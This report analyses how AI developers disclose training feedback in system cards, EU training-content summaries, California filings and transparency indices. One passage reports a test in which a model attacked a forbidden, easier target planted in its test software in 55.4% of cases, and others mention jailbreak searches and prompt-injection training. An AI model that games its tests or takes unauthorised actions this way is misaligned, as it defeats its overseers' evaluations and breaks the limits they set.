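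OpenAI discloses a little more in the Astra card, in a short passage on what it calls alignment values training. OpenAI writes that this training teaches the model to understand the Model Spec by "working through a large and varied set of ..." of how the principles apply in real situations. The training also teaches the model to think through particular challenges, including common sense when acting as an agent, signs of mental health problems in users, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or file.

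This is a direct, dated statement that the Model Spec played a part in training a named model, not only in testing it, and it is better evidence than anything in the card's section on data. It also gives some idea of the prompts. But "working through" examples could mean either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not say who wrote the examples, how many there were, or who or what gave the score, if there was one.

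The instructions that graders follow may also differ from the published document. OpenAI says that the Model Spec sets out principles for users under 18, and that age-specific provisions in its safety policies turn them into working rules. OpenAI built the new protections for teenagers into Astra's post-training. A grader deciding whether an answer about dieting is acceptable for a 15-year-old would probably need the detailed provisions as well as the Model Spec, because the principles alone would leave too many cases open.

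Rules can also influence a model without training if a developer puts them in the prompt. In both ChatGPT and the API, OpenAI prompted GPT-5.6 with a confirmation policy that tells the model when to ask the user before acting. OpenAI also trained the model to follow such policies. Testing the model with and without the policy in its prompt can separate the policy's effect from the model's own habits.

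For the Astra card, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with and without a policy in the prompt, using simulated office work with many chances to leak data or make unapproved purchases. Sol caused a harmful outcome in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%, so it was careful even without the policy. That fits OpenAI's statement that it trained Astra to take care over consequential actions, though a more capable model might make fewer such mistakes anyway. The test can't show which feedback source taught Astra to be careful.

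OpenAI had already moved another rule from the prompt into training. Earlier models needed extra instructions to stop them from overwriting users' files. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting files without those instructions, because it wanted them to work more independently. Here too, OpenAI states the goal but doesn't say who or what judged the models' behavior during training.

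### Training details inside the safety tests

These documents devote very little space to training data. In the PDF of the Astra card, OpenAI's section on data and training starts on page 6, and the next section starts on page 7. The chapters on alignment and monitorability (how well overseers can detect bad behaviour from the model's written reasoning) run from page 20 to page 71. Fable 5's card is 319 pages long, by Mowshowitz's count, and its sections on training data and crowd workers both begin on page 12. Google's card has eight numbered pages, and its two sentences about post-training data total 34 words.

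The level of detail differs as much as the length. OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for prompts that would get round GPT-5.6's safeguards, but the training section has no figure for the amount of feedback. In the Astra card it even gives the formula for adjusting a test score. HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, can favour long replies, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra scored 68.2 with answers that averaged 3,185 characters, and anyone can check the published result:

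68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) ÷ 500 = 64.7

A developer could describe a training reward in the same way, with a weight for each component and a penalty for length. The training sections of the OpenAI and Google cards include no such description.

Some of the most specific statements about training are in the chapters on testing, because readers can't interpret test results without them. If a developer has trained a model on questions very like those in the test, a high score may show only that the model learned those questions. OpenAI therefore explains that AI attackers generated training data to make Astra more resistant to manipulation, and that half of the prompts in one set of tests came from an attacker OpenAI had kept out of training. This shows that AI systems wrote some of the post-training prompts, a fact missing from the section on data.

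In another test, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test software, where they were not supposed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. In a note added six days after release, OpenAI said that it had not built training tasks to target this test, but that its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

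OpenAI therefore discloses that the reward included a penalty for cheating. This comes closer to describing the feedback than anything in the card's training section, though OpenAI doesn't give the size of the penalty or say who or what detected the cheating. In the card's overview, OpenAI also says that the improvements to Astra's alignment extended to "our grading during reinforcement learning". It evidently changed the grading, but it doesn't identify the old grader or the new one there.

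Some passages about user conversations describe testing rather than training. To measure factual errors, OpenAI tested Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave after release, OpenAI had it write new replies to past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the replies automatically. From this, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its rules on harassment. These conversations came only from users who allow their data to be used "for model improvements", so that permission covers testing as well as training.

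Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro raises the same difficulty with its testers. Specialist teams outside the development group attacked the model to find weaknesses, and Google DeepMind passed their main findings to the developers. The developers may have responded with new training data, a filter in the product or no change. If they added training data, the testers influenced the model's behaviour, possibly without producing any preference labels.

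## What the law makes developers publish

Developers largely decide how to describe training in a system card. In the European Union, they must also publish a summary of each model's training content on a standard form, whose instructions mention both human labelling and AI feedback. These summaries are easier to compare than system cards, but companies have put similar information under different headings, and the form leaves out most of what a full account of feedback would include.

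### Article 53 and the Commission's form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including an open-weight model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, which came out in July 2025, nine days before the requirement took effect.

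The Commission says in the notice that a summary must cover every stage of training, "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning". Without that sentence, a developer might have argued that a contractor's choice between two answers is not "content".

Feedback was still not the Commission's main concern. The Act's preamble gives copyright holders as its example of who should benefit from the summaries, and it asks for them to be "generally comprehensive" instead of technically detailed. Large companies therefore have to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by volume, but they describe everything that people labelled for them in a single text box.

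Feedback could appear in three places on the form. One is section 2.4, on user data, where the Commission asks whether the developer trained on people's interactions with the model, and whether it trained on data from its other products. A thumbs up and the conversation that prompted it both belong in this section.

Section 2.5 covers synthetic data, which the Commission defines as the outputs of another AI model used directly for training. The Commission's examples of such training are distillation and alignment, including "AI feedback through reinforcement learning". Developers have to name any general-purpose models they used that are on the market and give some information about any other models they used. This is the only section of the form where a reader might learn which model served as an AI judge.

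Section 2.6 covers data that the other sections don't. Its examples include "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" and "human generated data through reinforcement learning". The developer ticks Yes or No and, if the answer is Yes, describes the data in its own words.

Some feedback does not clearly fit any of these sections. The form has no field for automatic checks, presumably because a unit test is a program, not training content. DeepSeek uses V4 to judge its own answers during training, and a developer could argue that this does not involve "another" AI model. The Commission also excludes AI models that only clean or enrich data, so a developer might not report using a model to remove millions of doubtful preference pairs, even though the model would have determined which human judgements were used in training.

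Developers could report labels from a data vendor in either of two sections. Section 2.6 fits best if the developer commissioned the work, and section 2.2.2, which covers private data from third parties, fits best if it bought a finished dataset. Section 2.2.2 requires the developer to name a dataset only if the name is already public. The Commission tells developers to report each dataset once, under the most relevant heading, so a developer that answers No in section 2.6 may still have used human labelling.

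### Why the form does not reveal the mix

The European Commission states that the form "does not require disclosure of the exact mix and composition of data sources". The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, including exactly how developers select data and train on it. Developers report the amount of each type of data by picking one of three ranges. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

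Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared 11 summaries and found GPT-5.5 in the same top range as SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only three billion parameters. Ranges this wide are even less useful for feedback. Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons for Llama 2. If each came to about 1,000 tokens, their share of a 10-trillion-token training set would be

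1,418,091 × 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.014%

The total would have changed by less than 1% if Meta had collected fifty times as many comparisons, or none. The ranges also combine all sources, so even narrower ranges would not separate human labels from AI labels.

The form therefore addresses two of the six questions that a full account would answer. It shows roughly who or what judged, and it requires the developer to name the model versions covered. It does not cover the raters' instructions, the prompts they saw, the number of judgements or the weight of each source in the reward.

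### Where human feedback appears in the filings

The table compares five summaries: Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark. The second column lists anything related to feedback that appears in each summary's general description of the data.

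| Model | General description (1.3) | User data (2.4) | Synthetic data (2.5) | Other sources (2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompts and preference data used in reinforcement learning | Yes to both questions: feedback buttons, chats and coding sessions that users allow, possibly staff use of internal models | Yes: kinds of model, but no names | Yes: acquired physical texts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Human-generated text | No for the model itself, Yes for other products, such as ChatGPT and Codex | Yes: GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and unnamed specialised models | Yes: data created by OpenAI, vendors and professionals |
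| Gemini 3 Pro family | Instruction-tuning, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data | Data from users of Google products, such as chats with Gemini | The Gemini 3 family, and possibly internal models | Data that Google acquires, generates or gets from its workforce |
| Grok 4.5 | Data from users and contractors | Yes to both questions: interactions with Grok | Yes: xAI's own models, including "Grok" | Yes: data created by xAI and third parties |
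| Muse Spark | Data that vendor networks and Meta staff "curated and enriched" | Yes to both questions: services like Facebook and Instagram | Yes: unnamed models, for "ideal responses" and other data | No |

The Gemini row has no Yes or No because, according to Maynard, Google answered only three of the six questions about types of source. A missing answer does not mean No. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", to the question of whether it had licensed data commercially from rightsholders, and ticked that.

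Anthropic is the clearest of the five about preference data. It lists preference data for both text and images and says it used them in reinforcement learning. It does not say in its summary who or what expressed the preferences, and the only source it gives in section 2.6 is physical texts. However, the system card for the same model has a section on crowd workers. Anthropic may have bought the preference data from vendors and reported them with its other private datasets, which it describes only as covering "diverse domains and content types". The preferences may also have come from AI models or users, and the crowd workers may have done other work.

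A reader who read only section 2.6 would get the wrong impression of Muse Spark too. Meta answers No there, but elsewhere in the same document it credits "external vendor networks and Meta personnel" with curating and enriching the data. It repeats that sentence in the section on private third-party datasets, so it may have classed the vendors' work as improvements to data it already had. It also lists "ratings" among its methods of curating data but doesn't explain who did the rating. Alternatively, Meta may have commissioned no human labels for Muse Spark. That would be a surprising change from Llama 2, and its answer in section 2.6 isn't enough to show that it happened.

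OpenAI says more about people in this section than the other four do. It reports working with vendors and "experienced professionals" to create data that represent real office and professional work. OpenAI disclosed this because of the EU form, having left it out of the training section of Astra's system card. The card omits even the old sentence about users and trainers. But to "create data" could mean writing tasks, answering them or grading the model's answers. The phrase could describe a lawyer who drafted a sample contract or one who ranked two contracts written by Astra.

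None of the five companies names a vendor, and the form does not require it.

### How OpenAI could answer both No and Yes about users

OpenAI seems at first to contradict itself in section 2.4. It denies using data from user interactions with the model, then says it may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, to train models including Astra.

The wording of the two questions explains how both answers can be true. The first is about interactions with "the AI model", which on this form is GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI on 3 September 2026. The public could not have chatted with Astra while OpenAI was preparing it for release. People had been using ChatGPT with earlier models, and OpenAI evidently counts those conversations under the second question, about "other services or products".

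The answers are also easy to misread. A reader who saw only OpenAI's first answer would conclude that the company does not train on users' chats. The first question can also reasonably be read another way, because the Commission introduces the section as covering interactions with a provider's "AI models", in the plural. Anthropic answered Yes to both questions for Claude Opus 5 in a summary dated the day the model came out, so it may have been counting conversations with earlier Claude models or its employees' use of unreleased versions. Two companies with identical practices could therefore give opposite answers to the first question.

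OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), dated three months after that model's release, gives the same pair of answers. By then people had used GPT-5.5 a great deal, but the No could still be accurate if OpenAI had done no further training on those conversations. The No would become harder to defend after an update, because OpenAI writes that the Astra summary applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", and a later release could well learn from conversations with the first one.

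The wording about users is also too general to distinguish ratings from conversations. Anthropic mentions thumbs and feedback buttons, but mainly as a way for users to let it train on a chat, and it does not say whether the rating itself was used as a reward. A developer might train on a conversation as text, use the prompt to generate new answers, or treat the user's rating as a judgement. The user is a source of feedback only in the last case. Anthropic's sentence about its employees is ambiguous in the same way, although it does add a group that outsiders might not have thought of.

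### What the filings tell about AI judges

Four of the five companies clearly answer Yes to the question about synthetic data in section 2.5, and Google, which gives no clear answer, also describes using it. None of the five mentions AI feedback or an AI judge there, even though the Commission lists AI feedback as an example. The entries describe models that generate data, which fits distillation but would be an odd way to describe a model choosing between two answers.

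OpenAI does the most to identify the models that were sources of synthetic data. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources for Astra, and GPT-5.4 as a source for GPT-5.5. What GPT-5.4 learned from its raters could therefore have influenced Astra both directly and through GPT-5.5. The filings do not show how much of it reached Astra, or whether the older models wrote answers for Astra to imitate or graded Astra's own answers.

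The form calls for the names of any models on the market that were used to produce synthetic data. Anthropic gives only the kinds of model it used, such as large language models and vision-language models, and adds that some were its own unreleased models. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an assessment of the filing, also notes that Anthropic does not list the models. This is a significant gap for safety researchers, because any of those models could also have been a judge.

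Google's summary covers many models at once, so it is unclear which ones made training data for which others. Google says it used the publicly available Gemini 3 family to make synthetic data. Gemini 3 Pro was the first of that family, so no member was publicly available to help train it before its release. The statement makes more sense for later members such as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Some of the text is too general to show how one company's methods differ from a competitor's. In August the company behind Grok expanded its answer on synthetic data, and 43 consecutive words of the new passage match OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary. Both companies say they create data for areas where specialised training data are "comparatively scarce", and both list the same uses, from instruction following to safety. The passage may be true of both companies.

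### Dates, versions and updates

The dates on the forms are sometimes more informative than the descriptions. OpenAI reports that its crawler gathered web pages for Astra until about May 2026, but that the newest training data dated from 6 August, four weeks before release. Data from those last months must have come from another source. For GPT-5.5, the crawling ended in December 2025 and the newest data came from February 2026. Because developers do post-training last, such late data could be users' conversations or feedback from people or AI models. It could also be newly licensed archives, so the gap suggests post-training data but doesn't prove it.

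Google's entry does not allow the same comparison. For the date it last collected data, Google gives the model's knowledge cut-off, January 2025. A knowledge cut-off usually refers to the text a model learned from before post-training. People could compare Gemini 3 Pro's answers only once some version of the model existed, so Google probably collected part of its preference data after January 2025.

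The Commission lets several models share a summary if the contents would be identical, as long as the developer specifies which models the summary covers. Google writes that its family includes models "such as" Gemini 3 Pro Image, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five others, which leaves the list open. Vague answers make sharing easier, since "human-preference data" would describe the feedback for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash even if their raters and rewards were very different.

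A summary of an updated model can reveal more, because the rules allow a developer to describe only the data it added. SpacexAI (formerly xAI) issued the second version of its Grok filing, *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), on 12 August to cover Grok 4.6, a version of Grok 4.5 with additional post-training. The added data included "anonymized Cursor workflow data", from the AI code editor Cursor. These data could record which of the AI's suggestions programmers kept, which would be a form of user feedback, or they could be ordinary records of people at work.

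SpacexAI also added facts about how it makes training data in general. It says that its employees and "tutors" create data when nothing suitable exists, that Grok 4.3 is a source of synthetic data, and that tutors used its models to produce conversations that could help train Grok 4.5. Those conversations were both synthetic and directed by people, so they don't fit a simple split between human and AI data. The company could presumably have included these details in July, since they concern Grok 4.5. The July version had only a sentence in section 2.6 about xAI and third parties creating data in "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

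DeepSeek also describes V4's training data outside the EU form. In a model card of April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) says that its research team produces question-and-answer pairs for post-training, by hand or automatically, and that a small portion may be based on what users type. Each of the five summaries in the table omits which group produced at least some of the post-training data. But the card's account of the data leaves out the rubrics and self-judging that DeepSeek describes in its technical report. That report, which no regulator designed, contains much more information about who judged V4's answers.

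### Deadlines, fines and the first inquiries

A developer must publish the summary by the time it puts a model on the EU market. If it trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the rules applied.

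For the first year, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, had no power to enforce the rules. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported that after nearly a year only four providers had published summaries, all for models that were small, open-source or both. The larger companies published theirs as enforcement approached. The first version of Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July 2026, at least seven months after the model's release. The first version of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July, 97 days after release and four days before enforcement began.

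Since the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, which include the largest developers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them.

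The AI Office's job is narrower for the summaries. The European Commission can act against a provider that fails to publish one, and it can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly. It does not plan to check whether a developer used particular works in training. An inspector could easily notice a blank field, but the AI Office would need the company's internal records to discover that a summary had omitted a large set of preference labels.

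AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that collects and grades the summaries, now lists 80 of them, including one for Claude Opus 5.5. It also has a preliminary list of 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers found none, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers say finding the documents has been the hardest part of their work because companies don't publish them in a consistent place or format. Some of the 46 models may therefore have summaries that the researchers haven't found.

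The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that they covered cybersecurity, safety and respect for copyright, but did not name the recipients. The requests followed a series of security incidents at AI laboratories.

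An investigator looking into copyright is likely to examine scraped websites and licensed archives, and less likely to examine the work of people who compared two answers, which raises few copyright disputes. Later inquiries have moved towards safety. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October, and in November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such an inquiry could well cover the details of training, such as whether the reward had encouraged a model to break into systems. But the companies' replies go to the regulator, which has to protect confidential business information, so the public might learn little from them.

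SpacexAI's fuller summary shows that a company can improve its disclosure without a published ruling against it. The company issued the new version ten days after enforcement began and twelve days before the first formal requests. The new powers may have prompted the extra detail, or the company may just have used the release of Grok 4.6 as an occasion to revise the text.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

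Since 1 January 2026, California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) has required developers to publish high-level summaries of the data used to train generative AI systems that they make available in the state. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the summaries must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, among other things.

The Act counts fine-tuning as part of training, so it covers more than pretraining. Unlike the EU form, it requires developers to describe the types of label in labelled datasets. A developer that used preference data might have to mention rankings or quality scores. Developers must also give a general range for the number of data points and state whether they used synthetic data. A complete answer could still leave out who applied the labels, what instructions they followed, and how much the labels counted in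 the reward.

xAI went to federal court to block the law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sets out its two constitutional claims. Under the Fifth Amendment, which protects property, xAI argues that the state would force it to give up trade secrets. Under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, it argues that the state would compel it to speak. Sokhansanj considers the law modest on its face and noted in January 2026 that California had not yet enforced it, but thinks the case worth following because companies could reuse the same arguments against other laws.

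Six months later, xAI published its EU summary for Grok 4.5, which disclosed training on data from users and contractors. The summary suggests that xAI could describe its sources in broad terms without revealing anything it considered too valuable to publish. It does not defeat the company's case in California, because the two laws require different details and a company can comply with one while believing that the other goes too far. The harder dispute is over specifics, such as the owners and sizes of individual datasets.

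### Securities filings as evidence

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, and investors can sue over serious errors or omissions in it. The company therefore has a strong reason to be accurate, so any statement there about human data or AI feedback would be good first-hand evidence. But whether a fact has to be included depends on whether it would matter to an investor. A developer that relied on one data vendor might have to disclose the risk of losing it, but have no reason to publish the raters' instructions or the number of comparisons they made.

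Spending on human data would not show how much of the reward came from that data, because a source's share of the budget can be very different from its share of the reward. A company-wide total would also not show which models the data had influenced.

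## How independent scorers rate the disclosures

Two research groups have read many of the developers' papers, system cards and legal filings and scored how open the developers are. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about their main model, using anything the company has made public. The AI Accountability Lab grades the training summaries that EU law requires. Both groups judge whether a developer has stated something clearly, but they can't check whether it is true because they have no access to the developer's internal records.

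### How the index works

Wan and colleagues published the third edition of the index in December 2025. They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 are "upstream" indicators, about the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, 30 are about the model itself, and 36 are about its use after release. Each indicator has notes on what counts as an adequate answer, with an invented example.

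Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, filled in the form themselves. The researchers used public documents to draft answers for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. An AI agent built on Claude 4 helped with the search, and people checked what it found. The agent found many isolated facts about how companies manage their models after release, but very little about training that the human readers had missed.

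Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, which left 138 of the 1,300 scores to settle by discussion. Two people who handed out points at random, each at the average rate, would agree on about

0.407² + 0.593² ≈ 52%

of the scores. The criteria therefore seem clear enough for different readers to apply in much the same way.

Companies then had a chance to reply, which raised the mean score from about 31 to a final 40.7, an increase of 9.7 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's score partly reflects how much effort it puts into answering the researchers.

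IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46 and Meta 31.

### The seven indicators on feedback

Seven of the upstream indicators directly concern post-training feedback. The table shows five leading developers' scores on those seven and their upstream totals.

| Indicator | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | Meta (Llama 4) | xAI (Grok 3) |
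|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of new human-generated data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions to the people who make it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Their pay, location and protections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sources of synthetic data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Purpose of synthetic data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stages of training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Objective of each stage | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
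| All upstream indicators (out of 34) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

No company in the table earned a point for what it disclosed about the people involved. A company's overall score also doesn't reliably predict its upstream score. Anthropic finished 15 points ahead of Meta overall but earned fewer upstream points.

Google's four points are based on real information. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google says it made synthetic data with models from the Gemini 1.5 and 2.X families. It used models to help write hostile prompts, then revised the bad answers through human intervention and methods "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI". It also had models interact with each other to produce prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning. This is first-hand evidence about a named model, and it partly shows which prompts the feedback covered.

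Google doesn't define "critic" in the Gemini 3 Pro card, but for Gemini 2.5 it abbreviates "human and critic feedback" as "RLHF/RLCF". The separate label suggests that the critic is a distinct source of feedback, and makes it less likely that Google meant a reward model trained on people's choices. The scorers accepted Google's list of training stages as complete, although it ends with RLHF and omits the critic.

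Anthropic has made some useful statements that its zeros don't reflect. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card, in which Anthropic says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic also lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of character traits among the techniques it used on Claude 4. This links Constitutional AI to a released model as of a known date, which the 2022 paper could not do. Anthropic doesn't specify which parts of the method it used or how much the AI's judgements counted, and the statement doesn't cover later models.

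The scorers gave Anthropic no point for training stages because it mentions techniques without saying in what order it uses them. They also gave no point for instructions. Anthropic had published instructions for raters in earlier research, but the scorers could not tell whether it still used them, so they were right to be cautious.

The scoring for working conditions is cruder. To score above 0, a company must disclose the workers' pay, the countries where at least a quarter of them live, and their protections. Anthropic described protections, including well-being standards for its crowd-work vendors, but not pay, and scored 0. OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" and also scored 0.

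OpenAI gives that answer for six of the seven indicators in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. It describes the stages of training with a sentence about using ten times more computing power for reinforcement learning and for reasoning, which the scorers found uninformative. They also found OpenAI's usual sentence about users, trainers and researchers too unclear to earn a point for describing how it acquires data. OpenAI's only upstream point is for naming its web crawler. To explain what a data source is, the scorers' form gives the second-hand example that the Associated Press is "reportedly" one for OpenAI.

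Meta got the point on the indicator for ways of acquiring data, although its answer does not look complete. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta lists public data, licensed data and information from its own products. Elsewhere in the report, it mentions annotation and credits the quality of the Llama 4 models to distillation from a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, but its list includes neither human annotation nor synthetic data. A reader who took the point as proof of a full answer would conclude that Meta had used neither. Google mentioned human-preference data in its answer to the same question but did not get the point, because it wrote "for example" and so left its list open.

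xAI's zeros on training stages and objectives follow from its published scores in other areas, which already add up to 14. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* contains one detail about user feedback, from a separate indicator on usage data. In its privacy policy, xAI says that it may collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and use them to develop and improve its service. The scorers gave no point, because that does not identify the data used to build Grok 3.

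Readers who rely on the main paper alone could misjudge which companies disclose their training stages and objectives. Wan and colleagues write that about half do, and mention Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the next sentence, but all three score 0 on both indicators in their company reports.

### What a perfect score would leave out

IBM earned all 34 upstream points, but a developer could do the same without disclosing its feedback mix. No indicator requires developers to disclose how many judgements they used in training or how much weight each source had in the reward. The indicator on data size covers all training data together, with no separate figure for preference labels.

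The index also covers only the five largest sources of each kind of data by volume. This was a sensible concession to companies that had disclosed nothing when asked to list all their sources. But a small panel of doctors could strongly influence a model's medical answers without being among the five largest.

A company can earn some points by disclosing very little. For example, it can earn the point for working conditions by stating that it does not know what they are. In the 2024 edition, several companies disclosed that they used no human labour to create training data. This is informative if true, but the scorers could not inspect the companies' records to check.

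IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Few developers disclose such a figure, but it does not show how much of the $2 million paid for human judgement.

### Whether openness really fell

The mean score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the results, treats this as a fall in openness. The scores only partly support that conclusion, because the researchers changed the test and scored a different set of companies, fewer of which prepared their own answers.

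The first two editions used the same 100 indicators. For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only nine of them unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest. They also raised the standard for several. For example, a company could once earn a point with a general description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it aimed for in post-training. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points.

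The four newcomers also lowered the average. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop.

In 2024, all 14 companies prepared their own reports, each disclosing previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, 7 of the 13 companies prepared their own. Stopping had no consistent effect on scores. Anthropic and the French company Mistral both stopped, and Anthropic's score fell by 5 points while Mistral's fell by 37.

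Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven had lower scores in 2025, including OpenAI (down 14 points) and Meta (down 29). IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored substantially higher on the harder test. Some companies also withheld information they had previously disclosed. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The evidence suggests that some companies became less open, but it doesn't show that openness fell by 17 points. The trend in disclosure about feedback is even less certain, because the researchers added the questions about synthetic data only in 2025.

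The December 2025 edition was still the latest on Stanford CRFM's site a year later. A journal published the same paper in 2026, so a citation with that date refers to the same scores. All five developers in the table have since released newer models, so some of the zeros may be out of date. For example, OpenAI names three earlier models as sources of synthetic data in its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra. That would probably have earned at least part of the credit that o3 missed.

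### Grades for the EU summaries

The AI Accountability Lab gives each EU summary two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency and one for usefulness. It describes its method in a peer-reviewed paper. It also publishes notes on each summary and scores for each section of the form. The two grades can differ a good deal; for example, Kolibri-1, from the German developer Aleph Alpha, received A+ for transparency and C+ for usefulness.

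By early December 2026, the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. The table gives the range of grades for some developers and the number of models that the lab thinks need a summary but for which it found none.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Summaries not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
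| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ | 0 |
| NVIDIA | 2 | C+ to B | C+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

Pleias, a small French developer of open models, and the publicly funded Swiss AI Initiative did far better than any of the large companies, which shows that a developer can fill in the form well. They may have an easier job, though, since a developer that trains mainly on public datasets can name them without revealing a licensing deal or a vendor.

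OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI received similar grades, from C to C+ for transparency and from D+ to C for usefulness. On the index, xAI had scored 32 points below Anthropic. The EU form may have narrowed the gap by making every company answer the same questions, although the graders also assessed newer models and a narrower subject.

Readers can learn little about feedback from an overall grade, because feedback takes up only a small part of the form. The lab is particularly concerned with how vague answers affect copyright holders, so a D+ for usefulness might reflect a poor list of websites more than a poor account of human raters. The notes on individual sections are more helpful, such as the lab's remark about the unnamed models used to produce Claude Opus 5's synthetic data.

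OpenLLM France's summary for Luciole Base received an A+ for usefulness, while its summary for Luciole Instruct 1.1, a version trained to follow instructions, received a B+. Both received an A for transparency. The lower usefulness grade may mean that post-training is harder to document than pre-training, but this is only one pair of grades, and the summaries may differ for other reasons.

Some of the 46 models on the missing list may not need a summary of their own. Google has the most, with 14, but its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family has an open-ended list of models, so Google might argue that it covers some of the 14. OpenAI has a graded summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, although one system card covers all three.

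### Where the two sets of scores disagree

IBM leads the index by a wide margin, but the lab lists four of its models as missing summaries, and none of the 80 summaries it found are for IBM models. Writer, also in the index's top three, has two missing and none found. The index and the lab could both be right, since IBM voluntarily answered 100 questions about Granite 3.3 in 2025, while the lab was looking for a particular legal document about later models. But a buyer's impression of IBM's openness could differ greatly depending on which ranking they looked at.

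DeepSeek's summary for V4 has one of the lowest pairs of grades on the grading lab's list, below those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet DeepSeek's technical report describes rubrics and self-judging, and it discloses more about the judges of DeepSeek's current models than OpenAI or Anthropic discloses about theirs. The lab grades only the EU filing, so information in a technical report does not raise the grade.

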